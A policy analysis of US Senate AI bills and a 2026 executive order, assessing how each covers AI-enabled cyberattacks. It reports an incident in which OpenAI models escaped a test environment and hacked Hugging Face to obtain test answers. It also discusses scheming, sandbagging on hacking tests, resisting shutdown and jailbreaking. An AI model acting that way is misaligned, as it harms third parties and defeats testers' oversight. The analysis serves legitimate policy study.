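The bill required the under secretary to fine anyone who broke any of its provisions, or any regulation under it, up to $1 million a day. The same maximum applied to a developer that released a model without testing it and to a data centre owner who forgot to report an address. The bill set no minimum, so the under secretary could have fined the data centre owner a few dollars.

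If a regulation had required developers to wait, a developer that released A 95 days early would have faced at most $95 million in fines. A company that expected to earn more than that from being first to market might have released A early and paid the fines. It would not have risked prison, because the under secretary had not yet prohibited A. The Attorney General's power to go to court would have mattered more than the fines, since a judge could order the company to withdraw access.

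The bill defined deployment as an action by the developer, so its penalties might not have applied to an employee who secretly put A's weights on the internet, though other laws on theft and trade secrets would probably have applied. The bill also gave victims no right to compensation, so a hospital that lost its patient records to an attacker using A would have had to rely on existing law.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

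The sponsors presented the bill as a light burden on industry. Senator Moran said they had written it after hearing from technology companies, the government and others, and Romney said he wanted to reduce the risks "without hampering American innovation". The Center for AI Policy, which supported the bill, thought it would add a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation", and cited the presumption of approval and the 90-day limit.

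The burden seems manageable for the largest developers. A company that has spent over $100 million on a training run can afford to test the resulting model, and most of these companies already tested for cyber risks. A three-month delay would cost them more, because a rival might release a similar model in the meantime, but rivals above the threshold would face the same reviews. The bill did not exempt small firms that retrain other companies' models, and the burden would be heavier for them.

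Opponents of licensing had also defended open release, and the bill partly addressed their concerns. It did not ban open weights, and officials who wanted to stop a publication would have to act within a deadline and give reasons. But an official could still forbid a developer to publish, and this power was central to the free speech objection that Americans for Prosperity had raised in 2023. The sponsors mainly answered that the bill applied only to the most advanced models and to a short list of extreme risks.

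The bill required the standards for customer checks to protect personal and commercially sensitive information, and required the office to set up procedures for protecting what companies reported to it. The office's files would have been an attractive target because they would have contained test results showing what each model could do for an attacker and descriptions of how each developer guarded its weights. The bill did not set security standards for the office's computers, although federal agencies already have to follow general ones.

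### Fifteen days in the Senate

The senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, records no further action. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended with the Senate's adjournment on January 3, 2025, which is recorded in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

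The bill's supporters had not expected it to pass. The day after its introduction, the Center for AI Policy wrote that it had come too late for that Congress and called it a blueprint for 2025. ARI, another advocacy group, called it a "launchpad for action next Congress". Romney had hoped it would start a discussion with the incoming Trump administration. He had not run for re-election and left the Senate when the Congress ended, but the other four sponsors stayed.

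There is no sign that any of them reintroduced it. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists no new version among its bills on AI developers, but it covers only a selection of bills.

Parts of the design returned in the House in the FRONTIER Act. Like S. 5616, it would put an under secretary of commerce in charge of frontier models. It would also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which S. 5616 did not. The maximum fine for some violations would be $10 million a day, ten times as high as in S. 5616.

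## September 2025: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which tests models without naming cyber

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025, almost nine months after S. 5616 expired. The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test frontier models for a wide range of dangers, from loss of human control to harm to labour markets. The text published by the U.S. Senate does not contain the word "cyber" or name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The two senators' 2023 licensing plan did not either.

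The bill does not name cyber harm, though its more general terms could cover it. Like S. 5616, it sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and calls for tests before release, but it is not a successor to that bill.

The sponsors did not mention cyber in their statements either. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal of "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gave loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries" as examples of what the programme would study. Axios and the trade publications FedScoop and Nextgov did not mention cyberattacks in their reports on the bill. A year later, the sponsors cited hacking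 by AI agents in a letter seeking a vote on the bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### The definition of an "adverse AI incident"

The programme would collect data on how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists six kinds of incident, most of which could include cyber harm.

| Kind of incident | Cyber harm it could include |
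|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter |
| Risk of weaponization by an adversary of the US government | Foreign spies or terrorists use a model to attack computers |
| Threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure | Anyone uses a model to attack a power grid |
| Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets | Very little, except perhaps mass spying through hacked phones |
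| Scheming | A model hides its hacking skill from testers |
| An attempt at any of these | A break-in fails |

Loss of control is the broadest of the six. The bill describes seven forms of it, including disobeying instructions, changing safety rules without permission and resisting shutdown. Only the seventh, unpredictable behaviour, has to be harmful to count. A model that answers in French after a user asks for English has technically disobeyed its instructions, so officials would have to decide which failures were worth studying.

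Scheming means that a model deceives the people who design or operate it. This matters for cyber tests because a model that deliberately fails a hacking exercise will look safer than it is.

The bill's long definition of "adverse incident" only describes what the tests should measure. The bill does not require developers to report an adverse incident or fine them for causing one. If criminals used a model to shut down a fuel pipeline, the developer would not have to tell the government unless the Secretary of Energy asked. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* identified this gap and quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who said testing before release is important "but it is not enough". He wants developers to report harm discovered after release.

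### Four cyber cases

The definition still affects what the department can ask for. Developers must hand over materials "necessary to carry out the program". If a type of cyberattack falls outside the definition, a developer could argue that the department does not need materials to test for it.

| Case | Best clause | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by a foreign state | Weaponization | Good, with some doubt about spying |
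| Ransomware gang | Critical infrastructure | Depends on the victim |
| Model attacks outside systems on its own | Loss of control | Very good |
| Theft of weights | Weaponization | Good only if the thief is an adversary |

In the first case, Russian intelligence officers use Model A, the invented general-purpose model, to break into an American defence contractor and copy its files. The bill refers to a federal list of foreign adversaries, which includes Russia. It does not define "weaponization", so Model A's developer could argue that copying files is spying and involves no weapon. That argument is weak because the weaponization clause requires only a risk of weaponization, and a model that helps an intruder read files can usually help delete them too. If the officers entered an electricity company's control system instead, the infrastructure clause would also apply. The weaponization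 clause would not apply if a friendly government spied on the contractor.

It is less clear whether the weaponization clause covers a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Besides foreign adversaries and designated terrorist organizations, the clause covers "another adversary of the United States Government". Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, so they would probably take this one to mean a group hostile to the government, not one that only wants money. The clause would be more likely to cover a gang that worked under a hostile government's protection.

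The remaining clause, on infrastructure, takes its definition from a 2001 law. The text on govinfo defines critical infrastructure as systems, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Because virtual systems count, locking the computers that run a pipeline would be enough, even if the gang did not physically damage the pipeline.

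It is harder to say whether the clause covers an attack on a hospital. The government treats health care as a critical infrastructure sector, but losing one rural hospital would hardly debilitate the nation's health. Officials could reply that a model able to lock one hospital's records threatens the reliability of hospitals generally. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* still describes defining and identifying such infrastructure as an area of enduring concern. The clause would not cover an attack on a florist on any reading. S. 5616 would have required developers to test for "cyber risks" regardless of the victim.

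The bill applies most clearly when a model attacks on its own. If an agent is told to speed up a database and logs in to a supplier's server, it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", even if it causes no damage. If it conceals the login from the people running it, it is also scheming, and if the supplier's defences stop it, the clause on attempts applies. The July 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, which prompted a House bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), would probably qualify as loss of control.

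It is somewhat unclear whether the clause applies if the person running the agent gave it a very broad order, such as to find more computing power by any means, because the agent would then have done roughly what that person intended. But the clause also refers to the agent's designers, who would not have intended a break-in.

The bill doesn't mention the theft of model weights. If a Chinese intelligence service steals them, the theft creates a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, which the bill covers. That clause probably doesn't apply if an employee sells the weights to a fraud gang. Even where it applies, the programme is designed to test models rather than the security of the servers that hold them. The bill has no equivalent of the security standards in the April 2024 framework and S. 5616.

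### The Energy Department's tests

S. 2938 would require the Secretary of Energy to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The Department of Energy would offer standardized and classified tests, whereas S. 5616 would have had developers test their own models.

The tests would have to "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques that officials expect in the real world. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting an attack as a scene in a novel. The programme would use red teams with skills "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". For cyber, this could mean people who can do the work of a foreign intelligence service. They could measure how much a model helps experts, which a test on amateurs would miss. Where feasible, the department would also arrange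 independent assessments and blind evaluations, in which testers presumably would not know whose model they were testing.

Classified testing suits cyber partly because officials could use secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work, and criminals could not use the results to choose the best model. But hospitals and power companies might not learn what to prepare for. Blumenthal presented the bill as a way to inform the public, but it requires reports only to developers and Congress.

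The bill does not require the Energy Department to consult CISA or the NSA, or to hire cyber specialists. The national laboratories employ such specialists, but a secretary more interested in superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at most tasks) could make little use of them.

Developers would have to provide a model's code, training data and weights if the department asked. With the weights, a red team could retrain A until it no longer refused requests, as an attacker could after an open release. The training data might show whether A had learned from a large collection of working attack programs.

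The duty to provide materials may begin before release, because the bill counts anyone taking steps to start a training run as a developer. The Secretary could arguably request information while A was still in training. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) nevertheless criticized the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The criticism is fair in practice, because developers would not have to tell the department about a new model, and officials can't request information about a model they don't know exists. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a developer could run an untested model on its own networks, where an autonomous cyberattack might begin.

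### A bar on release without a pass mark

A developer could not release a covered model unless it took part in the programme and provided what the Secretary requested. The bill contains no safety criteria and does not mention approval, although some press coverage suggested otherwise. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria" before release, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval". If the tests showed that a model could shut down a power grid, the department could report the danger and recommend safeguards, but it could not prohibit the release because of the result.

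However, the department might be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define "participate". On a narrow reading, a developer participates by joining the programme and answering requests. The word "offer" supports this reading, since people can usually decline an offer. On a wider reading, participation includes completing the tests. In support of this, the department is expected under the bill to give participants a report based on test results.

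The difference between the two readings would matter if the department were short of staff. If it could test only 20 of the roughly 57 models a year that Epoch AI's projection implies, developers could release the other 37 under the narrow reading. Under the wider reading they would have to wait, and S. 2938 has no equivalent of the 90-day limit in S. 5616. The department might therefore delay harmless models, even though it could not reject a model for being dangerous.

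Congress could avoid this by giving the department a fixed period for testing, after which a developer that had cooperated could release its model.

The bill sets no start date for the bar on release, so the bar would apply as soon as the bill became law, although the programme might not exist for another 90 days. It would also cover models already on the market, because selling access counts as deployment. A court would probably not punish developers for failing to join a programme that did not exist, but the senators could have avoided the question by delaying the bar.

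Anyone who broke these rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, the amount S. 5616 would have set as the maximum. A small firm that substantially modified a covered model would face the same minimum as the company that trained it, even if the small firm had only failed to provide a document. Biometric Update expected the fine to deter even the largest companies. That is uncertain, because the minimum fine for a full year would be $365 million, less than 4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The bill sets no upper limit, so the fine could be much higher, but it doesn't specify who would decide the amount. It contains no prison term.

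### The 360-day plan

The sponsors designed the programme partly to gather evidence for a later law. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. If the programme took the full 90 days to start, officials would have about nine months to test models and write the plan.

The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Licensing could therefore return, but only if Congress passed another law. The plan would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and options for government action if superintelligence seemed likely. The options the programme developed could include nationalization.

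Cyber misuse fits more clearly within the plan's scope than within the incident definition. The plan must analyse "weaponization potential", and the user need not be an adversary of the government, so officials could include what a ransomware gang might do with a model. The plan must also cover self-replication, which MIRI had wanted the April 2024 framework to address. A thorough Secretary could use the plan to recommend a licence for models with advanced hacking skills, regardless of their training compute.

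The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The end date applies to the programme but not to the separate section that bars developers from releasing models without taking part in it. Read literally, the bill would make it illegal to release a frontier model after the programme ended, though a court would be very unlikely to accept that reading.

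### Models A and B under the bill

Model A would fall under the bill because its training used 2×10^26 operations. Unlike S. 5616, S. 2938 covers every model above the threshold, whatever its purpose, so A's developer could not avoid the tests by claiming that A was built for translation.

With its refusals in place, A helps 8 out of 100 amateurs break into the practice network. Suppose the department's red team teaches the amateurs a jailbreak and the number rises to 26. The department would describe the weakness in its report and recommend that the developer fix it. The developer could release A unchanged, or publish the weights, which would let users remove the refusals altogether and bring the number to 30.

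The bill sets no baseline, so officials could compare A with no AI, with models below the threshold or with its rivals. The choice matters less than in S. 5616, because no release would depend on the result, but it could still influence the plan for Congress. Reporting that A adds 25 successes per 100 compared with no AI would make a much stronger case for licensing than reporting only that it adds 2 compared with its rivals.

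Model B, the smaller model that specializes in finding software flaws, would fall outside the programme because its developer used only 5×10^25 operations. Biometric Update warned that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold, and B is an example. The Secretary could propose a new definition that included B, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature.

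### Whether compulsory disclosure is regulation

Critics objected less to the tests than to mandatory participation. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, acknowledged that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory oversight of developers, but called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would be penalized for withholding information. He expected it to become active regulation.

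Coyle's description is right, because a rule that bars a company from selling its product until it hands over information is regulation in the ordinary sense. His prediction is also plausible, since the bill directs the Secretary to recommend licensing.

Reason magazine quoted a stronger objection from Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". On the narrow reading of "participate", this is wrong, because the department could not stop a developer that cooperated. On the wider reading, a slow department could block a release by not finishing its tests. Ball's objection is therefore a good reason to add a deadline, but not to abandon the tests.

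Supporters emphasized what the government would learn. MIRI argued that disclosure would give officials the understanding they need to act later. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praising the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie said that, as ARI understood them, the tests would look for weaponization and loss of control.

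The Foundation for American Innovation would prefer to keep testing voluntary. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), it criticized the same provisions after Senator Marsha Blackburn put them in her own draft. It pointed out that CAISI, in the Commerce Department, already tests models in partnership with developers. It argued that a second programme would duplicate that work, and that Congress would give the Energy Department no extra money for it. The group also warned against turning a government tester into an "FDA for AI models", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

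The point about money is strong, because skilled red teams are expensive and 90 days is a short time to find them. But if testing is voluntary, a developer that is in a hurry or suspects its model will do badly can decline, and its model may be the one that most needs a test. Congress could deal with both problems by making the tests compulsory and paying CAISI to run them.

The most serious cyber objection came from the foundation, which argued that a copy of the weights in the Energy Department would give foreign spies another target. The department suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and Russian intelligence entered its business networks in 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached a site in Kansas City that makes parts for nuclear weapons. If the department collected the weights of every frontier model, a single break-in could expose them all.

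The department could keep the weights on classified networks, which are separate from its business systems, but the bill does not require this. It would be safer not to take copies at all. The bill lets the Secretary decide what to request, and a red team can do much of its work on the developer's own servers, using a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The bill should at least have required the department to work this way where possible and to delete any weights it no longer needed.

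Coyle also noted that the bill sets no limits on sharing the information, including under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. That law already exempts trade secrets and classified material, so a stranger could not get A's weights just by asking. The limits on sharing within the government are less clear. CISA could use the test results to warn power companies, and an intelligence agency could use them to improve its own attacks. The senators should have specified who could receive the results and for what purpose.

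### The same programme in Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her draft on March 18, 2026. The announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented it as a single federal rulebook for AI, covering subjects from children's safety to copyright. Her office calls it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, from the initials of its full title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance*.

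Title VI of the draft would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. It repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, including the compute threshold, the six kinds of incident, the ban on release, the minimum fine, the 360-day plan and the seven-year limit. It does not mention cyber either, so the results in the four cases would be nearly the same.

Title VI leaves out S. 2938's opening statement that AI poses risks to national security and public safety. The omission could matter slightly, because a court might have used that statement to interpret "weaponization" broadly enough to include spying. The draft improves the timing, because most of it would take effect 180 days after enactment. If the Energy Department met its 90-day deadline, the programme would exist before developers had to join it.

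Blackburn's draft deals with cyber in Title IX, which would give CAISI a basis in law. CAISI would publish voluntary guidance on protecting the systems that developers use to train models. It would also study how to secure AI systems from cyberattacks and, in consultation with CISA and Homeland Security, prepare a toolkit for responding to incidents. This work could help developers protect their weights, but the draft gives CAISI no new enforcement powers.

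Title IX directs CAISI to examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "energy-security" threats, but does not list cyber threats. A tool for attacking a power grid might count as an energy-security threat, but one for locking hospital records would not.

Title IX of the draft limits access to confidential material that companies voluntarily give CAISI and exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act. Title VI has no such protection for the weights and code that developers would have to give the Energy Department, although these would be far more useful to a thief.

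Victims of cyberattacks would gain most from Title VII, which contains the text of the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill. Senator Josh Hawley introduced that bill with Dick Durbin the day after S. 2938, and his office compared it to the law that lets parents sue the maker of a defective toy car. Under Title VII, patients harmed by an attack on a hospital's records could sue a developer that had failed to take reasonable care in designing its model. The hospital could not sue, because the draft gives that right only to individuals and attorneys general. Title VII has no compute threshold, so the patients could sue B's developer as well as A's. They would still have to show that the attacker had used the model and that the developer's carelessness had caused the harm.

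Blackburn had considered going further on cyber. An undated outline from her office, which has the same title as the March draft and is apparently older, includes the Energy Department programme but also proposes a new institute to evaluate AI risks, "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". It would have required large frontier developers to report regularly to Homeland Security and given them and their employees a way to report critical safety incidents anonymously. The March draft replaces the new institute with CAISI, does not specifically tell it to test models for hacking skill, and drops the reports to Homeland Security.

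## January to August 2026: cyber incidents and a bill based on capability

In early 2026, cyber threats were still one item among many in Senate AI bills. That changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Over the next four months, President Trump ordered agencies to test models for hacking skill, his administration forced two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would regulate models by what they can do, regardless of how much computation their training took.

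### Executive Order 14409

The administration had been considering checks on new models since at least the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026) reports that an early draft of the executive order would have made these checks mandatory. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Trump planned to sign a draft on May 21 but decided not to over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which made the checks voluntary.

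The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask whether a model they were working on qualified, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that would get early access to protect critical infrastructure. The tests cover only cyber, and the order does not mention the three other threats that the four senators had listed with it in 2024.

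The order counts the 30 days of review back from the date when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports often described the review as lasting up to 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give the model to its partners on September 1 and sell it to everyone on October 1, officials could have access from early August. A hospital supplier among the partners would then have a month to repair its software before attackers could use the model.

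The order also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. They were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These defensive measures would be useful even if no developer joined the review, because attackers can also use open-weight models.

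The review's main weakness was that developers could decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that it would leave gaps if major developers did so, if the criteria covered too few models, or if officials had too little time to find the risks. It also noted that the order relied on existing funds. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the order and asked Congress to make its protections mandatory.

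### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all users worldwide. Five Democratic senators described these events in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office.

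The department did not disclose its concern at first, but officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak. After private negotiations, Anthropic restored selected partners' access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. It released the model more widely in July, according to Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

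The order's promise of a voluntary system did not prevent any of this, because the order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. The department used its export powers instead. Those powers gave officials more control than most of the Senate proposals would have. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, would not have let officials take a model off the market because of a jailbreak.

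### The July incident

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their usual refusals reduced. Without being told to attack the company, the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

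Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it five days before OpenAI's announcement, when it did not yet know who was responsible. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but its safeguards hindered them, so they used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

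OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI had missed a chance to intervene earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and that the staff on duty traced the activity to AI agents but decided not to stop the test.

The incident is strong evidence that autonomous cyberattacks can happen outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced their refusals and told them to attempt advanced attacks within the test. But developers have to run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, so the risk will recur unless they contain the tests better.

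A second case had a simpler cause, which better training of the model would not have fixed. The security firm Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that it had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real website, so a model could attack the real site while following its instructions.

OpenAI said in its July 28 update that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This was the most important detail for legislators because a law that required tests only before release would not have applied to the model.

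### The senators' complaint about secret standards

The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order had made the threshold for covered models secret, but not the framework. Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, because a detailed description could show attackers which skills the NSA considers most useful. Publishing the rules for taking part would reveal much less, and developers need them to plan a release.

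Axios' sources described some of the contents the next day. According to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It left out open-weight models. Officials might therefore have reviewed Model B, the smaller model that finds software flaws, if it ran only on its developer's servers. They would not have reviewed it if the developer planned to publish its weights, although an open release is much harder to reverse.

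Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly sent their letter on the day of the announcement. They thought the government might have had good reasons to act in June, but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". Their nine questions included which standards and legal powers officials would use, which agencies would decide, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a repairable weakness or a capability that made a model too dangerous to offer. This distinction matters for cybersecurity because a model may still have the underlying skill after its developer fixes a jailbreak, which may take only days.

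The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Their evidence was mixed. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, Gioino (2026) reports that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought price and the freedom to retrain a model mattered more, though he agreed that the administration's approach made the problem worse. The senators also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model, which is stronger evidence that American safeguards can hinder defenders than that secret government rules drive them away.

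The five senators wanted Congress to write a public framework into law. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released its own framework. A coalition argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that members of Congress needed to see it while drafting their rules.

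### Warner's definition of a frontier model

Warner introduced his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act* (S. 5061) on July 21, the same day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In a speech prepared for that day, he argued that the country's worst security failures tend to follow warnings that nobody acted on in time, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*.

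The bill's text, as published by the U.S. Senate, defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition also covers systems that combine several models. It resembles the one in Executive Order 14110 but omits that order's restriction to broadly applicable models and its example of automated hacking. It does not mention cyber threats, although hacking is an obvious candidate for such a task.

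An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop a way to test which capabilities count toward the bill's threshold. CISA, the NSA, NIST and the Commerce and Treasury secretaries would each choose at least one member, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need Top Secret clearance. They could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers, though almost any decision about the threshold affects the companies that employ the best experts.

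The Board would have to give public notice of its meetings but could discuss classified information in private. It could therefore keep the exact test secret while publishing a usable rule, for example that a model is covered if it can break into a defended corporate network. The bill should have required the Board to publish such a rule.

The timetable is less practical.

| Step | Latest date after the bill becomes law |
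|---|---|
| Developers must give the NSA access before release | At once |
| Registry opens and Commerce sets up the Board | 90 days |
| Board holds its first meeting | 120 days |
| Board settles how to test capabilities | No deadline |

Developers would therefore have to decide which models the law covered before the Board had met. A developer in doubt could give the NSA access to every model it released, but the agency would then have to spend time on harmless models. Congress could avoid this by starting the duty 90 days after the Board published its first criteria.

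### Models A and B without a compute threshold

Model A, the hypothetical general-purpose model, would very probably fall under the bill. With its refusals in place, only 8 out of 100 amateurs succeed, but this would not exempt it, because someone could modify the model so that 30 succeed. Under the definition, officials must therefore consider a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards.

Model B fell outside the April 2024 framework, S. 5616 and S. 2938 because its developer used only 5×10^25 operations to train it. Coverage under Warner's bill depends on neither that figure nor B's narrow purpose. B is as good as A at finding software flaws, so if the Board decided that this skill at A's level posed a serious risk, the bill would cover both models.

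B's position would be less clear if the Board counted only models that can carry out a whole attack. B can find a weak point in a hospital's login page, but it may not be able to get in, move to the records server and lock the files. B's developer would then have to ask how much modification "could be modified" allows. As with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a good deal of hacking skill can come from later training. With enough money and data, a skilled team could probably turn many ordinary models into hacking tools. The Board would need to limit how much modification counts, for example to what a team could achieve with $100,000 of extra training.

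A company might also create a covered system by connecting B to an AI agent able to exploit the flaws B found. The duties would then seem to fall on that company. The bill places them on a model's "provider" without defining the term, so officials would have to decide whether B's original developer had the same duties.

The bill also leaves open whether "high" performance is measured against a fixed standard or against other models. Suppose the Board covers any model that helps at least 25 out of 100 amateurs break into the practice network. That rule covers A, at 30, and the large models already on sale, at 28, but not the models trained with less computation, at 15. If those smaller models reach 25 two years later, the rule would cover them too, and many small firms would have to send their models to the NSA.

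A threshold that rose with the best models would spare those firms, but it would also exempt models that had become more dangerous. A better rule would keep a fixed standard for harm and exempt models that add little to what anyone can already download. The bill requires the Board to reassess its tests periodically, so the Board could adjust the standard without a new law. Under S. 5616 and S. 2938, Congress would have had to approve each change.

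The bill also doesn't require developers to test their models to find out whether it covers them. A large company would do so anyway, but B's developer might have only ten employees and not know that its product was capable enough to concern the NSA. The government could help by offering a free screening test.

### Access for the NSA

A provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model "into interstate or foreign commerce". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as a checkpoint without a licensing regime. The bill does not require the NSA to finish its tests in 21 days, and the provider could release the model whatever the tests find.

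Three weeks may be enough to run automated attacks on a practice network, but a thorough review of a new model would probably take longer. The developer could also keep training the model after handing over a copy, and the bill does not specify how much a model may change before the developer must give the NSA a new one. If A improved from 25 successes per 100 to 30 in those weeks, the NSA would have tested a weaker model than the one on sale.

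With the weights, testers could remove A's refusals and measure its underlying skill. But the NSA would also hold a copy of every frontier model, and the bill does not stop it from keeping the weights or using them in hacking operations. Executive Order 14409 makes access to volunteered models conditional on cybersecurity, protection against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. It is odd that a company would have clearer protection when it volunteers a model than when the law compels it to hand one over. Congress could copy the order's conditions into the bill and require the NSA to delete weights it no longer needs.

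The duty begins only when a provider is about to put a model into commerce, and the section's title refers to "public release". It therefore probably would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype in July. The NSA would have received GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and might have warned OpenAI about the model's abilities, but it would have had no power to control how the company tested the model.

### A test-bed for hospitals and power companies

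S. 5061 would also require the NSA to run a secure test-bed for research on new models. Operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, could use the test-bed before a model's release to see how the model affects their systems. No earlier proposal in the Senate series offered defenders this kind of access.

For example, the maker of a widely used hospital records system could let B search a copy of its software for two weeks. If B found 40 flaws, the company could fix the worst of them before B went on sale. The 21-day minimum leaves little time to write fixes, test them and persuade every hospital to install them, so the test-bed would work better with the longer head start that the White House's order allows.

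Warner's office described the arrangement as a "mandatory secure testing environment" in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (2026). The bill mandates access for the NSA but does not plainly require developers to let outsiders use their models in the test-bed. It also directs the NSA to use computing resources that the government provides under Executive Order 14110, which Trump had rescinded eighteen months earlier.

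After testing a model, the NSA would share "voluntary security guidance" with its developer. The guidance would cover threats to the model itself and ways foreign actors might use it, including to hack critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't require the guidance to cover domestic ransomware gangs or models that attack without instructions, though the NSA could include both.

Providers would have to enter each frontier model in a NIST registry before release, though they could contest the need to register. The registry would give Congress and the public a rough count of frontier models, which the reports under S. 5616 would not have provided.

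### The fine for missing "voluntary" guidance

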